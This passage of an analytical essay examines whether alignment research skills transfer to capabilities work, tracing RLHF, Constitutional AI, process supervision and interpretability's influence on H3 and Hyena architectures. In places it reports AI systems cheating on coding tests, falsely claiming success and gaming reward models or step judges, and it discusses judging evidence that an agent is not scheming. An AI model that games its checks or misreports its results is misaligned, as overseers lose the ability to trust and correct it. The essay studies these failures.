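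Some of the work that goes into an assessment is crisp, such as writing the code for an experiment, where experts can agree on whether it is right. Other tasks lack clear criteria. From here on, "fuzzy tasks" will mean those that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. The second condition is needed because people can judge some things well without clear criteria, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues argue that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research than in capabilities research, because capabilities researchers usually pursue something they can measure. They reach this conclusion by reasoning, without counting tasks in either field.

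The argument rests mostly on two fuzzy tasks. The first is deciding what to infer about alignment from a measurement. Researchers can't put a powerful agent in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, or weaker models deliberately made misaligned. Someone then has to judge how far the results apply to the agent itself. If developers train a research agent on people's ratings of such judgements, it will learn any consistent mistakes in the ratings, and reviewers with the same blind spots are unlikely to notice them.

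The other fuzzy task is to combine many results whose errors may be related. The overall assessment can go wrong even if no single paper contains a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of why AI systems behave as they do.

An invented example illustrates how much this can matter. Suppose people start out thinking that scheming is as likely as not, and ten papers each report a result that is three times as likely from an honest agent as from a scheming one. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of honesty rise to 3^10 (59,049) to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.002%. Now suppose there is still a 10% chance that the theory the papers share is wrong, in which case their results are not evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about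 0.9 × 0.002% + 0.1 × 50%, or roughly 5%. Ten more papers that rely on the same theory would leave it at roughly 5%, but someone who treated them all as independent would become even more confident that the agent is honest.

In practice, the connections between results can be much harder to see than a shared theory. Agents may have the same weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and the whole field may rely on the same methods. Results can also be linked as a group even when no two are linked on their own. And a link can appear suddenly if a new agent learns a trick that many earlier papers assumed was beyond it.

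Human research has all these problems, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse with AI agents. Training agents on reviewers' approval removes the errors that reviewers notice but leaves those they miss. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. In one example, an agent names a test file "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under study that it is being tested for scheming. Agents can produce more papers than people have time to review properly, and may eventually rely on arguments that no human can follow.

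The evidence from existing models is suggestive, but it doesn't show much about what is special to alignment. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports from April 2026 that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But coding is as important to capabilities research as to alignment research, and they acknowledge that people can currently catch many such errors fairly easily. Carlsmith had already taken some comfort in the thought that companies have good commercial reasons to deal with cheating and flattery if these also hinder capabilities research.

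Finding a mistake late can do more harm in alignment research than in much of science. Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and no great harm came of waiting for experiments and a better theory to correct them. An overconfident safety assessment, however, could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned agent before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues therefore conclude that agents must learn to do fuzzy tasks reliably the first time.

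Bowkis and colleagues point out that forecasters and engineers who assess the safety of complex systems also have to combine related pieces of evidence. Some engineers use networks of probabilities to show which pieces of evidence depend on which others. These methods don't solve the problem of a shared assumption that nobody has noticed, but they suggest that alignment researchers are asking for an unusually good version of a skill that people outside AI research already practise and teach. Nobody has measured how often AI-written alignment research would fail in the way the paper describes.

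### Limits outside the researcher

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the main obstacles to alignment research are structural and that useful automation depends on building the capacity of institutions. Many plans for automated alignment research assume instead that a shortage of intelligence holds the research back, so that progress on alignment will keep pace with the risks as AI becomes more capable. Building on that assumption, some forecasters have predicted a critical period of 6 to 12 months in which most alignment work will get done.

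If so, even a large training differential might achieve little. An assistant could become much better at alignment research than at capabilities research and still produce few results that anyone acts on, because the organisation has no good way of using its work. The volume of papers that worries Bowkis and colleagues would be one practical example, since more capable agents don't give human reviewers more time. This argument bears on the value of separating the skills, not on how similar they are.

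### From feedback to skills

None of these works gives a reason to think that alignment researchers need a different kind of engineering. Bowkis and colleagues class writing experimental code as crisp, and the plan they criticise starts with agents that can already run experiments and design evaluations. Carlsmith likens empirical alignment work to the more scientific parts of capabilities research. The claim needs a small qualification for experiment design, because one of the hard tasks Bowkis and colleagues describe is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly. The designer still uses ordinary methods, such as changing one thing at a time and adding controls, but she has no reliable way to find out afterwards whether the experiment revealed what she wanted to know.

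A difference in feedback doesn't always mean a difference in skill. A rain forecaster and a climate forecaster may use many of the same statistical methods. But the rain forecaster finds out every day whether she was right, and over the years she learns how far to trust herself. Someone forecasting the climate in 2100 needs that self-knowledge at least as much and has far less chance to acquire it. Alignment researchers are in a similar position when they study systems more capable than any that exist. The arguments therefore support a difference in judgement, mostly about how far to trust indirect evidence, along with a habit of looking for the worst case. Capabilities researchers also need good judgement, but they find out sooner when theirs is wrong.

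Reinforcement learning needs a score. Developers can score the parts of alignment research that most resemble capabilities research, such as working code and better benchmark results, but they have no reliable score for the parts that set alignment research apart. The easiest training would therefore mostly improve shared skills and leave the training differential near zero, or negative if capabilities research gains more from those skills. Africa lists easy checking and clear specification among the properties that decide how soon AI automates a research task, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) warns that its results on measurable alignment tasks may not carry over to open-ended research.

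Developers could train the missing judgement indirectly. For instance, they could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it also gets better at designing new ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that this training is only as good as the tests. If the tests don't measure honesty, the model learns to predict something other than honesty.

Commercial pressure may help, since companies that want AI systems to do good science of any kind will have to train better conceptual judgement. A method that works for every science will presumably help capabilities research too, but alignment research could still benefit more. Suppose poor judgement about indirect evidence spoils a third of alignment projects and only a twentieth of capabilities projects. Training that fixed this would help alignment research much more, even though the skill is completely general.

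To test whether such training had worked, a developer would need problems with right answers that the model can't already know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after the model's training data ends, and sets of related events for the model to predict. A model could do well on both and still be wrong about a system unlike any that people have studied.

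## How human-feedback training spread from safety work to products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of safety research that ended up in commercial AI products. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers worried about misaligned AI turned it into a practical method, and OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT. The researchers described their work in enough detail to show what it required, although it wasn't designed to test how far alignment and capabilities skills overlap.

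### How the method works

RLHF suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer but can't write a formula that scores one. Language-model developers built on the version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). They usually start by training a model on example answers that people wrote, then take three more steps.

1. Collect comparisons. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than they gave scores.

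2. Fit a reward model. This is a second model that takes in a request *x* and an answer *y* and puts out a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). The developer adjusts it to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the comparisons:

   loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

Here *y*₁ is the answer that the person preferred, *y*₂ is the other one, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the gap between the two rewards into a probability. If the answers get rewards of 2 and 0.5, the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one is σ(1.5), or about 82%. The loss is 0.20 if the person did prefer it and 1.70 if they didn't, so surprising choices change the reward model most. Chess rating systems similarly turn the gap between two players' ratings into the chance that one beats the other.

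3. Train the original model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from where it started:

   *R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*))

   π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times as likely as before loses 0.46 points of reward.

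The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates what people want, and it is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained several models with progressively weaker penalties. At first people liked the results better, but with more optimization their preference fell while the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually, the summaries the reward model scored highest tended to be the ones people liked least.

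### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

The 2017 work was explicitly motivated by safety. If engineers write a reward formula for a robot that scrambles eggs, they will probably leave something out, and the robot may satisfy the formula without doing what anyone wanted. Christiano and colleagues cited worries about AI systems whose objectives differ from ours, and said that a way to communicate our real objectives would be a significant step towards addressing those worries.

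In their experiments, contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one that better matched a short description of the task. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots did nearly as well on eight standard tasks as they did when trained on the true score. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which nobody had a formula for scoring, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time.

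Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of earlier work on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, going back to at least 2011. They describe their own contribution as reducing the human feedback needed enough to make the method practical for modern systems. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did.

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI then applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 human comparisons. People preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained on this feedback to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model about ten times as large, trained only to imitate the human summaries, the figure was 43%. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, and adjusting for length reduced their advantage by about five percentage points.

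Stiennon and colleagues said they were motivated partly by long-term concerns about misalignment. They also wrote that their techniques could help with any task where people can judge the output.

InstructGPT extended the approach to the full range of requests from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the models' outputs. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of direct comparisons. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the request, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

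Ouyang and colleagues, most of whom belonged to OpenAI's alignment team, noted that this training cost little compared with pretraining GPT-3. They therefore concluded that spending more on aligning existing models would serve OpenAI's customers better than training larger ones. This finding also mattered commercially because OpenAI sold access to its models.

RLHF mainly improved how the model used abilities it already had, rather than making a small model more capable than one a hundred times its size. The contractors were judging how well an answer served the person who asked, and GPT-3 often ignored the request. On several standard benchmarks, such as reading comprehension and translation, RLHF initially made the model worse, though Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. The improvement applied to whatever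 the user wanted, and when asked for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational model trained in much the same way, in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. According to Christiano, some of the people who had done the research on summaries began applying the results in production, and this effort grew into a separate team.

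### AI feedback and step-by-step supervision

Two later methods took a similar path. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) wanted to find out whether AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, since people may not be able to check everything that more capable models do. In the first stage of their method, a model answers a request meant to draw out something harmful, criticises its answer according to a written principle, and rewrites it. The developer then trains a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, another model reads pairs of answers and picks the less harmful one according to a principle, and its choices replace the human comparisons in RLHF.

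Bai and colleagues wrote 16 such principles. They used 182,831 comparisons labelled by AI for harmlessness and 135,296 labelled by people for helpfulness. At a given level of helpfulness, the resulting model was less harmful than one trained on human labels for both. It also almost never gave evasive replies, which had been a problem with Anthropic's earlier assistant. Too much training caused new faults, such as telling people who had asked about racism that they were valued and cared for.

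After the labelling, the procedure is identical to RLHF, and nothing in it is specific to harm. A developer who wants better code or livelier stories only has to rewrite the principle. Bai and colleagues listed faster iteration among their reasons for the work, because changing the objective no longer meant collecting new human labels. This saves time on commercial objectives too.

The published results on step-by-step supervision included a gain in capability. Rewarding a model only for correct answers, called "outcome supervision", can reinforce faulty reasoning that happens to reach them. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared this with "process supervision", in which people judge each step of the reasoning. In the conference version, Lightman and colleagues (2024) report that process supervision did significantly better. Their best system solved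 78% of a representative sample from MATH, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and they released the 800,000 human judgements of individual steps used to train it.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* presents this as good news for alignment. Process supervision rewards a model for following reasoning that people approve of, and the reasoning is likely to be easier to read. Safer methods sometimes make models perform worse, which is known as an alignment tax. Process supervision improved performance, at least in mathematics, so its alignment tax was negative. OpenAI hoped that this would encourage developers to adopt the method. A negative alignment tax is also a spillover from safety research to capabilities, and a safety team that wants its methods used has good reason to seek one.

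### Training in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, much reinforcement learning for mathematics and code needs no reward model because it rewards answers that a program can check, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running tests. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says this removes, for final answers, two weaknesses of reward models: the models being trained can game them, and people can't easily see how they reach their scores. Models can also game automatic checks, as coding agents have done by cheating on tests.

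Step-by-step supervision is still used, mostly in a supporting role, and people do less of the labelling. *PRO-Step* (2026) traces the development from the work of Lightman and colleagues to methods that label steps automatically. In one common approach, a program has the model finish a solution many times from a given step and counts how often the final answer is correct. Newer models that judge steps also write out their reasons before giving a verdict. *PRO-Step* uses such a judge for questions that require searching documents, where each step must be logically sound and supported by the text. The judge's scores then help to build pairs of better and worse answers for further training, much as human comparisons do in RLHF.

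*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that these step judges typically fail on problems harder than the standard benchmarks. *VeriGate* (2026) argues that they help a model learn which steps earned the reward but should not be relied on as the main reward, because a model can exploit their errors without reasoning any better. Stiennon and colleagues had the same problem with summaries.

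Programs can't check the quality of many responses, such as advice, an essay or a delicate refusal. Developers still need a way to judge these, and preferences from people or AI systems remain the obvious source. Anthropic's advertisement for researchers on reward models suggests that the company still considers the problem worth hiring for. Developers publish too little about their training to show how much of it uses preferences and how much uses rewards from programs. The two methods are closely related, though, because if a program supplies *r* in the third step of RLHF, the rest of the training can stay much the same.

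### The dispute over credit

Paul Christiano, who for a time led OpenAI's early work on RLHF for language models, publicly defended that work in 2023 against the charge that it had done more for capabilities than for safety. He thought RLHF had so far had little effect on AI companies' revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that others would have developed it once it mattered commercially. He roughly guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI a few days closer.

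On the benefits, he argued that alignment researchers can't make much progress on hard problems until they have put the basic solutions into practice. More ambitious proposals, such as AI debate, use the same components as RLHF. He also thought that a field that avoided everything useful would never learn to make its ideas work in real systems.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was about the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, had done as much for capabilities research as an investment on the order of ten billion dollars. He also recalled that people working on RLHF used to tell him that a lack of RLHF wasn't holding back commercial products, because if it were, capabilities researchers would already be working on it.

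Christiano answered that ChatGPT also had a much better underlying model than the original GPT-3, was free, and was built for conversation. He thought the public had not noticed how good language models had become and would have found out soon anyway.

The InstructGPT results are evidence against the claim that imitation alone would have worked nearly as well as RLHF, at least in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues compared their largest RLHF model with one of the same size trained only on example answers, and the contractors preferred the RLHF model 73.4% of the time. It also won 71% of comparisons with GPT-3 given a well-chosen prompt, so its advantage over imitation was about as large as its advantage over careful prompting.

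The comparison wasn't quite fair to imitation, however, because the RLHF model had learned from rankings on another 33,000 prompts as well as from the example answers, which covered about 13,000. A fair test would spend the same human effort on writing more examples. Stiennon and colleagues had wanted to run a similar test, but it was too expensive. Christiano compared two later OpenAI models, one trained by imitation and the other with RLHF, and judged the difference to be real but modest.

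Average preference may also be the wrong measure for a product. A company deciding whether to launch a chatbot worries about the few replies that end up in the newspapers, and RLHF may help more with those. Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted some users in February 2023, as an example of what can happen without RLHF. But he relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the system. Another participant thought Microsoft had just done the supervised training badly, since other models trained without RLHF hadn't shown some of the same faults.

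The other uncertainty is how long the rest of the field would have taken. The history of learning from human preferences supports Christiano's view. Stiennon and colleagues mention earlier projects that used human feedback for translation, dialogue and story writing, and a 2019 summarization project in which another group trained on 2,500 human ratings. Stiennon and colleagues also took the drift penalty from work on dialogue. So people outside OpenAI's safety teams had most of the method's components.

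Habryka answered that by late 2022 no capabilities-focused laboratory had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. That overstates the case a little, because in December 2022 Bai and colleagues described the method as widely used and cited DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow among their examples. But Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's first large effort to apply RLHF to language models, had since moved to DeepMind and worked on Sparrow. The early adopters seem to have had many people in common, so it is hard to tell how soon an unconnected group would have built an RLHF system.

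The two men's estimates were closer than they first appeared. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that. If progress rose in proportion to money, one year at that level would bring later developments forward by about one to two and a half weeks, or less if returns diminish. Christiano's overall guess for the effect of releasing ChatGPT was one to four weeks. Habryka's was eight to sixteen, because he thought the new money would go more directly into the most advanced systems. Both estimates cover ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, while Christiano attributed much less.

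Nobody has measured these effects, but Habryka seems to have had the better case on how much RLHF contributed to a usable product, and Christiano on how temporary that head start was. But if other people would have developed RLHF within a year or two, the safety benefit was also smaller, because alignment researchers gained only a year or two of practice with it. Christiano replied that starting earlier let them move on sooner to harder problems. He conceded that much of this follow-up work hadn't gone well on GPT-3 and seemed to need larger models, so they could have waited. He had expected methods such as debate to work on models about a hundred times smaller than they needed.

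### Which skills moved

By the end of 2023, anyone could read the loss function, the drift penalty and Anthropic's principles, and download the Reddit comparisons and the 800,000 judgements of mathematical steps. A company with no alignment researchers could use all of these, so the method's popularity is little evidence that alignment and capabilities research share skills.

The problems researchers ran into show which skills the work required. One was building a reward model that reflects people's preferences. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their comparisons together, the reward model overfitted to them after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons for a given request at once. Their 175-billion-parameter reward models could be unstable in training, so they used a 6-billion-parameter one. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model was biased towards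 long summaries. Anyone who trains a commercial chatbot on human preferences has to notice and correct faults like these.

Another skill was getting reliable judgements from people. In an earlier OpenAI project, contractors had liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by writing detailed instructions, answering questions in a shared chat room and regularly checking whether the contractors agreed with them. The contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). For InstructGPT, OpenAI added a screening test for contractors. This work is closer to managing a team than to machine learning, and it is just as useful to a company collecting examples of good code or customer service.

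The remaining skill, keeping reinforcement learning stable, originally came from capabilities research. Christiano and colleagues used standard algorithms with settings that already worked on ordinary tasks, and the later teams used PPO, a general-purpose algorithm that John Schulman and others had published in 2017. Safety teams then learned to make PPO work on language models. They found, for example, that the network which estimates future rewards should be separate from the model, because otherwise its updates can damage the model early in training.

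The researchers' careers are better evidence of shared skills than the method's popularity. Schulman is an author of both the InstructGPT and step-by-step papers, and helped write OpenAI's plan for automated alignment research. Christiano believed that Schulman's team had also built ChatGPT. If people can go from inventing a training algorithm to writing alignment papers to building a commercial chatbot in five years, these jobs must have a lot in common. But this is a small, unusually talented group who might have done well at almost anything.

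An AI assistant trained in 2020 to do this kind of alignment research would have learned to fit reward models, manage human judgements and stabilise reinforcement learning. It would have been about as useful to the ChatGPT team as to alignment researchers, so the training differential would have been close to zero. The same skills matter for post-training more generally, a task that developers now give to AI agents as a test.

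RLHF probably overlaps with capabilities research nearly as much as any large alignment project would. It improves a model's average answer to ordinary requests, which is also what customers pay for. Christiano himself warned against treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment, and said researchers should have to show that such work helps with an important failure. He was most interested in failures too rare to show up in training, answers that people can't easily judge, and models that have information they don't report. Such projects would still use much of the same engineering. But much of the difficulty lies in working out whether a high score from the reward model means anything, and a product team can often leave that to its users.

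## How interpretability findings informed more efficient models

The people who developed RLHF also helped bring it into products, whereas interpretability influenced capabilities research less directly. A group at Anthropic published a finding about how language models work, partly for safety reasons, and a separate group based mainly at Stanford drew on it to design more efficient models. The links between the papers are easy to follow, but people disagree about how much credit interpretability deserves.

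### Induction heads

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models are Transformers, whose layers contain units called attention heads. A head compares each token with the earlier ones, weights them by relevance, and copies in information from those with high weights.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies two heads that work as a pair. Suppose a model has to predict the next token after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A head in an early layer has already attached to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" carries the record "cat". At the second "cat", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, picks out the token with the record "cat", which is "sat", and makes "sat" a more likely prediction. The induction head's rule is that if B followed A earlier in the text, B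 will probably follow A again. The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that the model can't have memorised as a phrase, and the paper uses repeated random sequences to identify these heads.

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads, or looser versions that match similar tokens instead of identical ones, account for most in-context learning. This is a model's ability to use the text in front of it to make better predictions, without any change to its weights. They measured it by how much lower the model's loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. Early in training this ability improves suddenly, and induction heads form at the same time. They analysed 34 Transformers and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. They considered their evidence strong and causal for small models made only of attention layers, but the evidence for large models was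 mostly correlational.

Later work supports part of the claim. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off all the induction heads in three models while the models predicted artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. This is causal evidence from larger models than in earlier work, although the sequences were artificial and the models were still small by commercial standards.

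Olsson and colleagues gave safety as their reason for the work. If researchers understood the structures that produce a model's outputs, they might fix problems more systematically and anticipate new ones. They also worried about in-context learning itself, because it makes a model's behaviour harder to predict after a long text. But in-context learning is much of what makes language models useful, so anyone designing a replacement for attention would want to preserve it.

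### The cost of attention

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one. For *N* tokens, that is about *N*²/2 comparisons per head, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A Transformer also has to store information about every token so far while it generates text, so its memory use grows with the length of the text.

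State-space models avoid both problems. They keep a fixed-size list of numbers, the state, and update it at each token:

*x*ᵢ = *A x*ᵢ₋₁ + *B u*ᵢ
*y*ᵢ = *C x*ᵢ + *D u*ᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ is the input at token *i*, *x*ᵢ is the state, *y*ᵢ is the output, and *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* are matrices that the model learns. Writing one more token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. In training, a fast Fourier transform can be used to process the whole text at once, with computation that grows as *N* log *N*. When a text grows from 1,024 tokens to 65,536, the computation for attention increases by a factor of 4,096, whereas computation that grows as *N* log *N* increases by a factor of about 102.

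The drawback is that everything the model may need later has to fit into the state. A Transformer can look back at the exact token it needs, but a state-space model has only what it stored before processing the question.

### From a recall test to H3

By 2022, state-space models did well on audio and time series but lagged behind Transformers on language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small tests to find out why. In the first, the model receives a string of symbols containing a special marker. When the marker appears again, the model must output the symbol that followed it the first time. In the second, called associative recall, the model receives key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", and must output that key's value, "2".

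Fu and colleagues trained two-layer models on these tests and compared the scores with results on ordinary web text. They measured the web text results in perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. S4D and Gated State Spaces are earlier state-space designs, and H3 is the new one.

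| Design | Marker test, % correct | Associative recall, % correct | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

From the failures, Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs lacked two abilities: storing a token because of what came just before it, and comparing tokens in different parts of a text. They built H3 to supply both. An H3 layer computes three signals from its input, *Q*, *K* and *V*, and combines them as

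*Q* ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(*K*) ⊙ *V*)

where ⊙ means multiplying number by number. In the example, SSM_shift delays *K* by one step, so that when the layer reaches "2" it still has a signal that the previous token was "a". Multiplying this signal by *V* lets "2" through into the part of the layer reserved for "a". SSM_diag holds on to it for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, *Q* switches on the same part and "2" comes out.

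H3 closed most of the gap with Transformers on web text. A hybrid that kept two ordinary attention layers reached a perplexity of 19.6, better than the Transformer's. A larger hybrid, with 1.3 billion parameters, generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar Transformer after a prompt of 1,536 tokens, and about 1.5 times as fast after 512.

Fu and colleagues wrote that Olsson and colleagues had inspired their tests, and cited the claim that the ability to solve such tasks accounts for most in-context learning. That was a reason to expect that a model improved on toy tasks would also do better on real text. The table mostly supports this, though Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tests and slightly better on web text.

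### Hyena and a screening procedure

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3 in *Hyena Hierarchy* and made the tests harder. They described their tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations. A vocabulary of ten symbols is enough to show whether a design can do recall at all, but larger vocabularies and longer sequences expose weaknesses that the small version misses. The researchers also added tasks such as counting and arithmetic.

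A Hyena layer alternates between a long convolution, which mixes information from the whole text so far using weights generated by a small neural network, and a multiplication by the input, which then selects what to pass on. On associative recall with 30 symbols and sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2% and H3 scored 0.6%. On ordinary text, a 355-million-parameter Hyena model nearly matched a Transformer of the same size (a perplexity of 9.2 against 9.1). Poli, Massaroli and colleagues reported that it used 20% less training computation, though the figures they list come to about 18%.

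Hyena's speed advantage depended heavily on text length. It was about 100 times as fast as a well-optimised version of attention at 64,000 tokens and twice as fast at 8,000, but slower on short texts because it used the hardware less efficiently. It overtook optimised attention somewhere between about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens.

A year later, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, turned such tests into a routine way to screen new designs. Testing a design properly means training many language models of different sizes, which is slow and costly. Their procedure first puts a tiny version of each design through six tasks that take minutes to train:

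- recalling values from keys;
- the same with keys and values several tokens long;
- the same with irrelevant tokens mixed in;
- copying selected tokens in order;
- compressing a sequence into a single token;
- memorising fixed facts.

They averaged the scores over several levels of difficulty and gave all fixed-state designs the same total state size, so that a design couldn't win just by having more memory. After screening 21 designs they trained more than 500 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, to check whether the small tests had predicted anything. Scores on the small tests did go with lower perplexity at scale. The relationship was strong among successive versions of Hyena and noisier between different families of designs. (Scores on the memorisation task hardly varied, so it was no help in choosing between them.)

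The screen's results also suggested combining designs, because Mamba, a newer state-space model, did best at compression and Hyena did best at recall with longer keys. For a given amount of training computation, the best hybrids used attention in about a quarter of their layers. The new designs had up to 20% lower perplexity than the best existing ones.

Poli, Thomas and colleagues said that research on the inner workings of Transformers had inspired their tasks, and cited Olsson and colleagues among others. The compression task came from a separate interpretability finding, that early layers often gather information from several tokens into one. In their ethics statement, the researchers said they expected their work to make large models cheaper and more widely available. This is a very direct acknowledgement of a spillover from the work of Olsson and colleagues, which had a safety aim,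 to research that was meant to improve capabilities and had no safety aim of its own.

### What became of these designs

Transformers were still the dominant design in 2026, and H3 and Hyena had proved weaker at recall than their early scores suggested. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) tested small models on associative recall with 32 pairs drawn from 8,192 symbols. The best attention models gave the correct answer a probability of 100%, Mamba about 90%, Hyena about 30%, and H3 at most 2%. H3's designers had tested recall with ten symbols. They had also shown in theory how an H3 layer could solve recall for four keys by reserving a separate part of itself for each, which would be an inefficient way to handle thousands.

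Arora and colleagues then used interpretability to find out how the successful models solved the task. They changed the key in the text so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the model's original internal activity at a single position. If restoring it at the value brings the answer back, the model must have stored the key-value pair there, as an induction head would. This happened in attention models and in Based, a hybrid of short convolutions and a cheaper form of attention, but not in Mamba. Further tests inside Mamba's layers showed that a small component, a convolution over a few neighbouring tokens, was linking keys to values. When they removed this component or shortened it to one token, Mamba couldn't learn the task.

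This is a more direct use of interpretability than anything in the H3 or Hyena papers. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons of architectures on such tasks had only looked at scores and had not intervened on the models' internals. Arora and colleagues didn't propose a new design, but someone who wants to improve Mamba now has a good reason to keep the short convolution. (On a second recall task, where keys and values need not be adjacent, Mamba managed without it.)

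Hybrids, which combine attention with state-space layers, have lasted better. In *Retrievit*, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) tested hybrids based on recent large-scale models, which place attention layers among Mamba layers or run the two side by side. Models of about 150 million parameters had to find a short sequence in a text and give the tokens that follow it. The hybrids needed about a tenth as much training data as pure state-space models to reach 95% accuracy, and the better hybrids learned faster than Transformers. Hybrids trained on texts of up to 100 tokens stayed close to perfect on much longer texts and got worse only at around 1,000 tokens. Even one attention layer after every four Mamba layers helped a great deal.

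But Transformers were still better than hybrids when a model had to report a token's position instead of what followed it. A hybrid's attention compute also still grows quadratically with sequence length, though a hybrid with attention in a quarter of its layers uses roughly a quarter as much of it as a Transformer.

### How much credit interpretability deserves

Researchers were using associative recall long before anyone described induction heads. *Neural Turing Machines* (2014) used it to test a neural network with an external memory. In that version, as *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (2018) describes it, the network receives a sequence of items, then one of them again, and must output the item that followed it the first time. This is almost exactly the induction rule. *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (2016) used a version with keys and values, and Fu and colleagues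 cite that paper as the source of the task.

Some safety researchers think interpretability deserves only a small share of the credit for these models. Studying how models perform toy tasks was not a new idea, and saying that one paper was "inspired by" another doesn't show how much later the work would have happened without the earlier paper. Many people already wanted an alternative to attention that used less compute.

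I would rate interpretability's contribution to H3 itself a little higher than that suggests, because Olsson and colleagues gave a reason to pick recall. The older papers included copying and sorting as well, with no evidence about which mattered for language.

The benefit was also smaller in the designs that lasted, which included some attention layers. Among models without attention, going from Gated State Spaces to H3 lowered perplexity by 3.0 points. With two attention layers added to each, the difference was only 0.2 (19.8 against 19.6), and both beat the Transformer. The speed also came partly from sources unrelated to induction heads. State-space models already generated text quickly, and Fu and colleagues sped up training by rewriting the Fourier transform to suit the hardware.

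### Whether to publish

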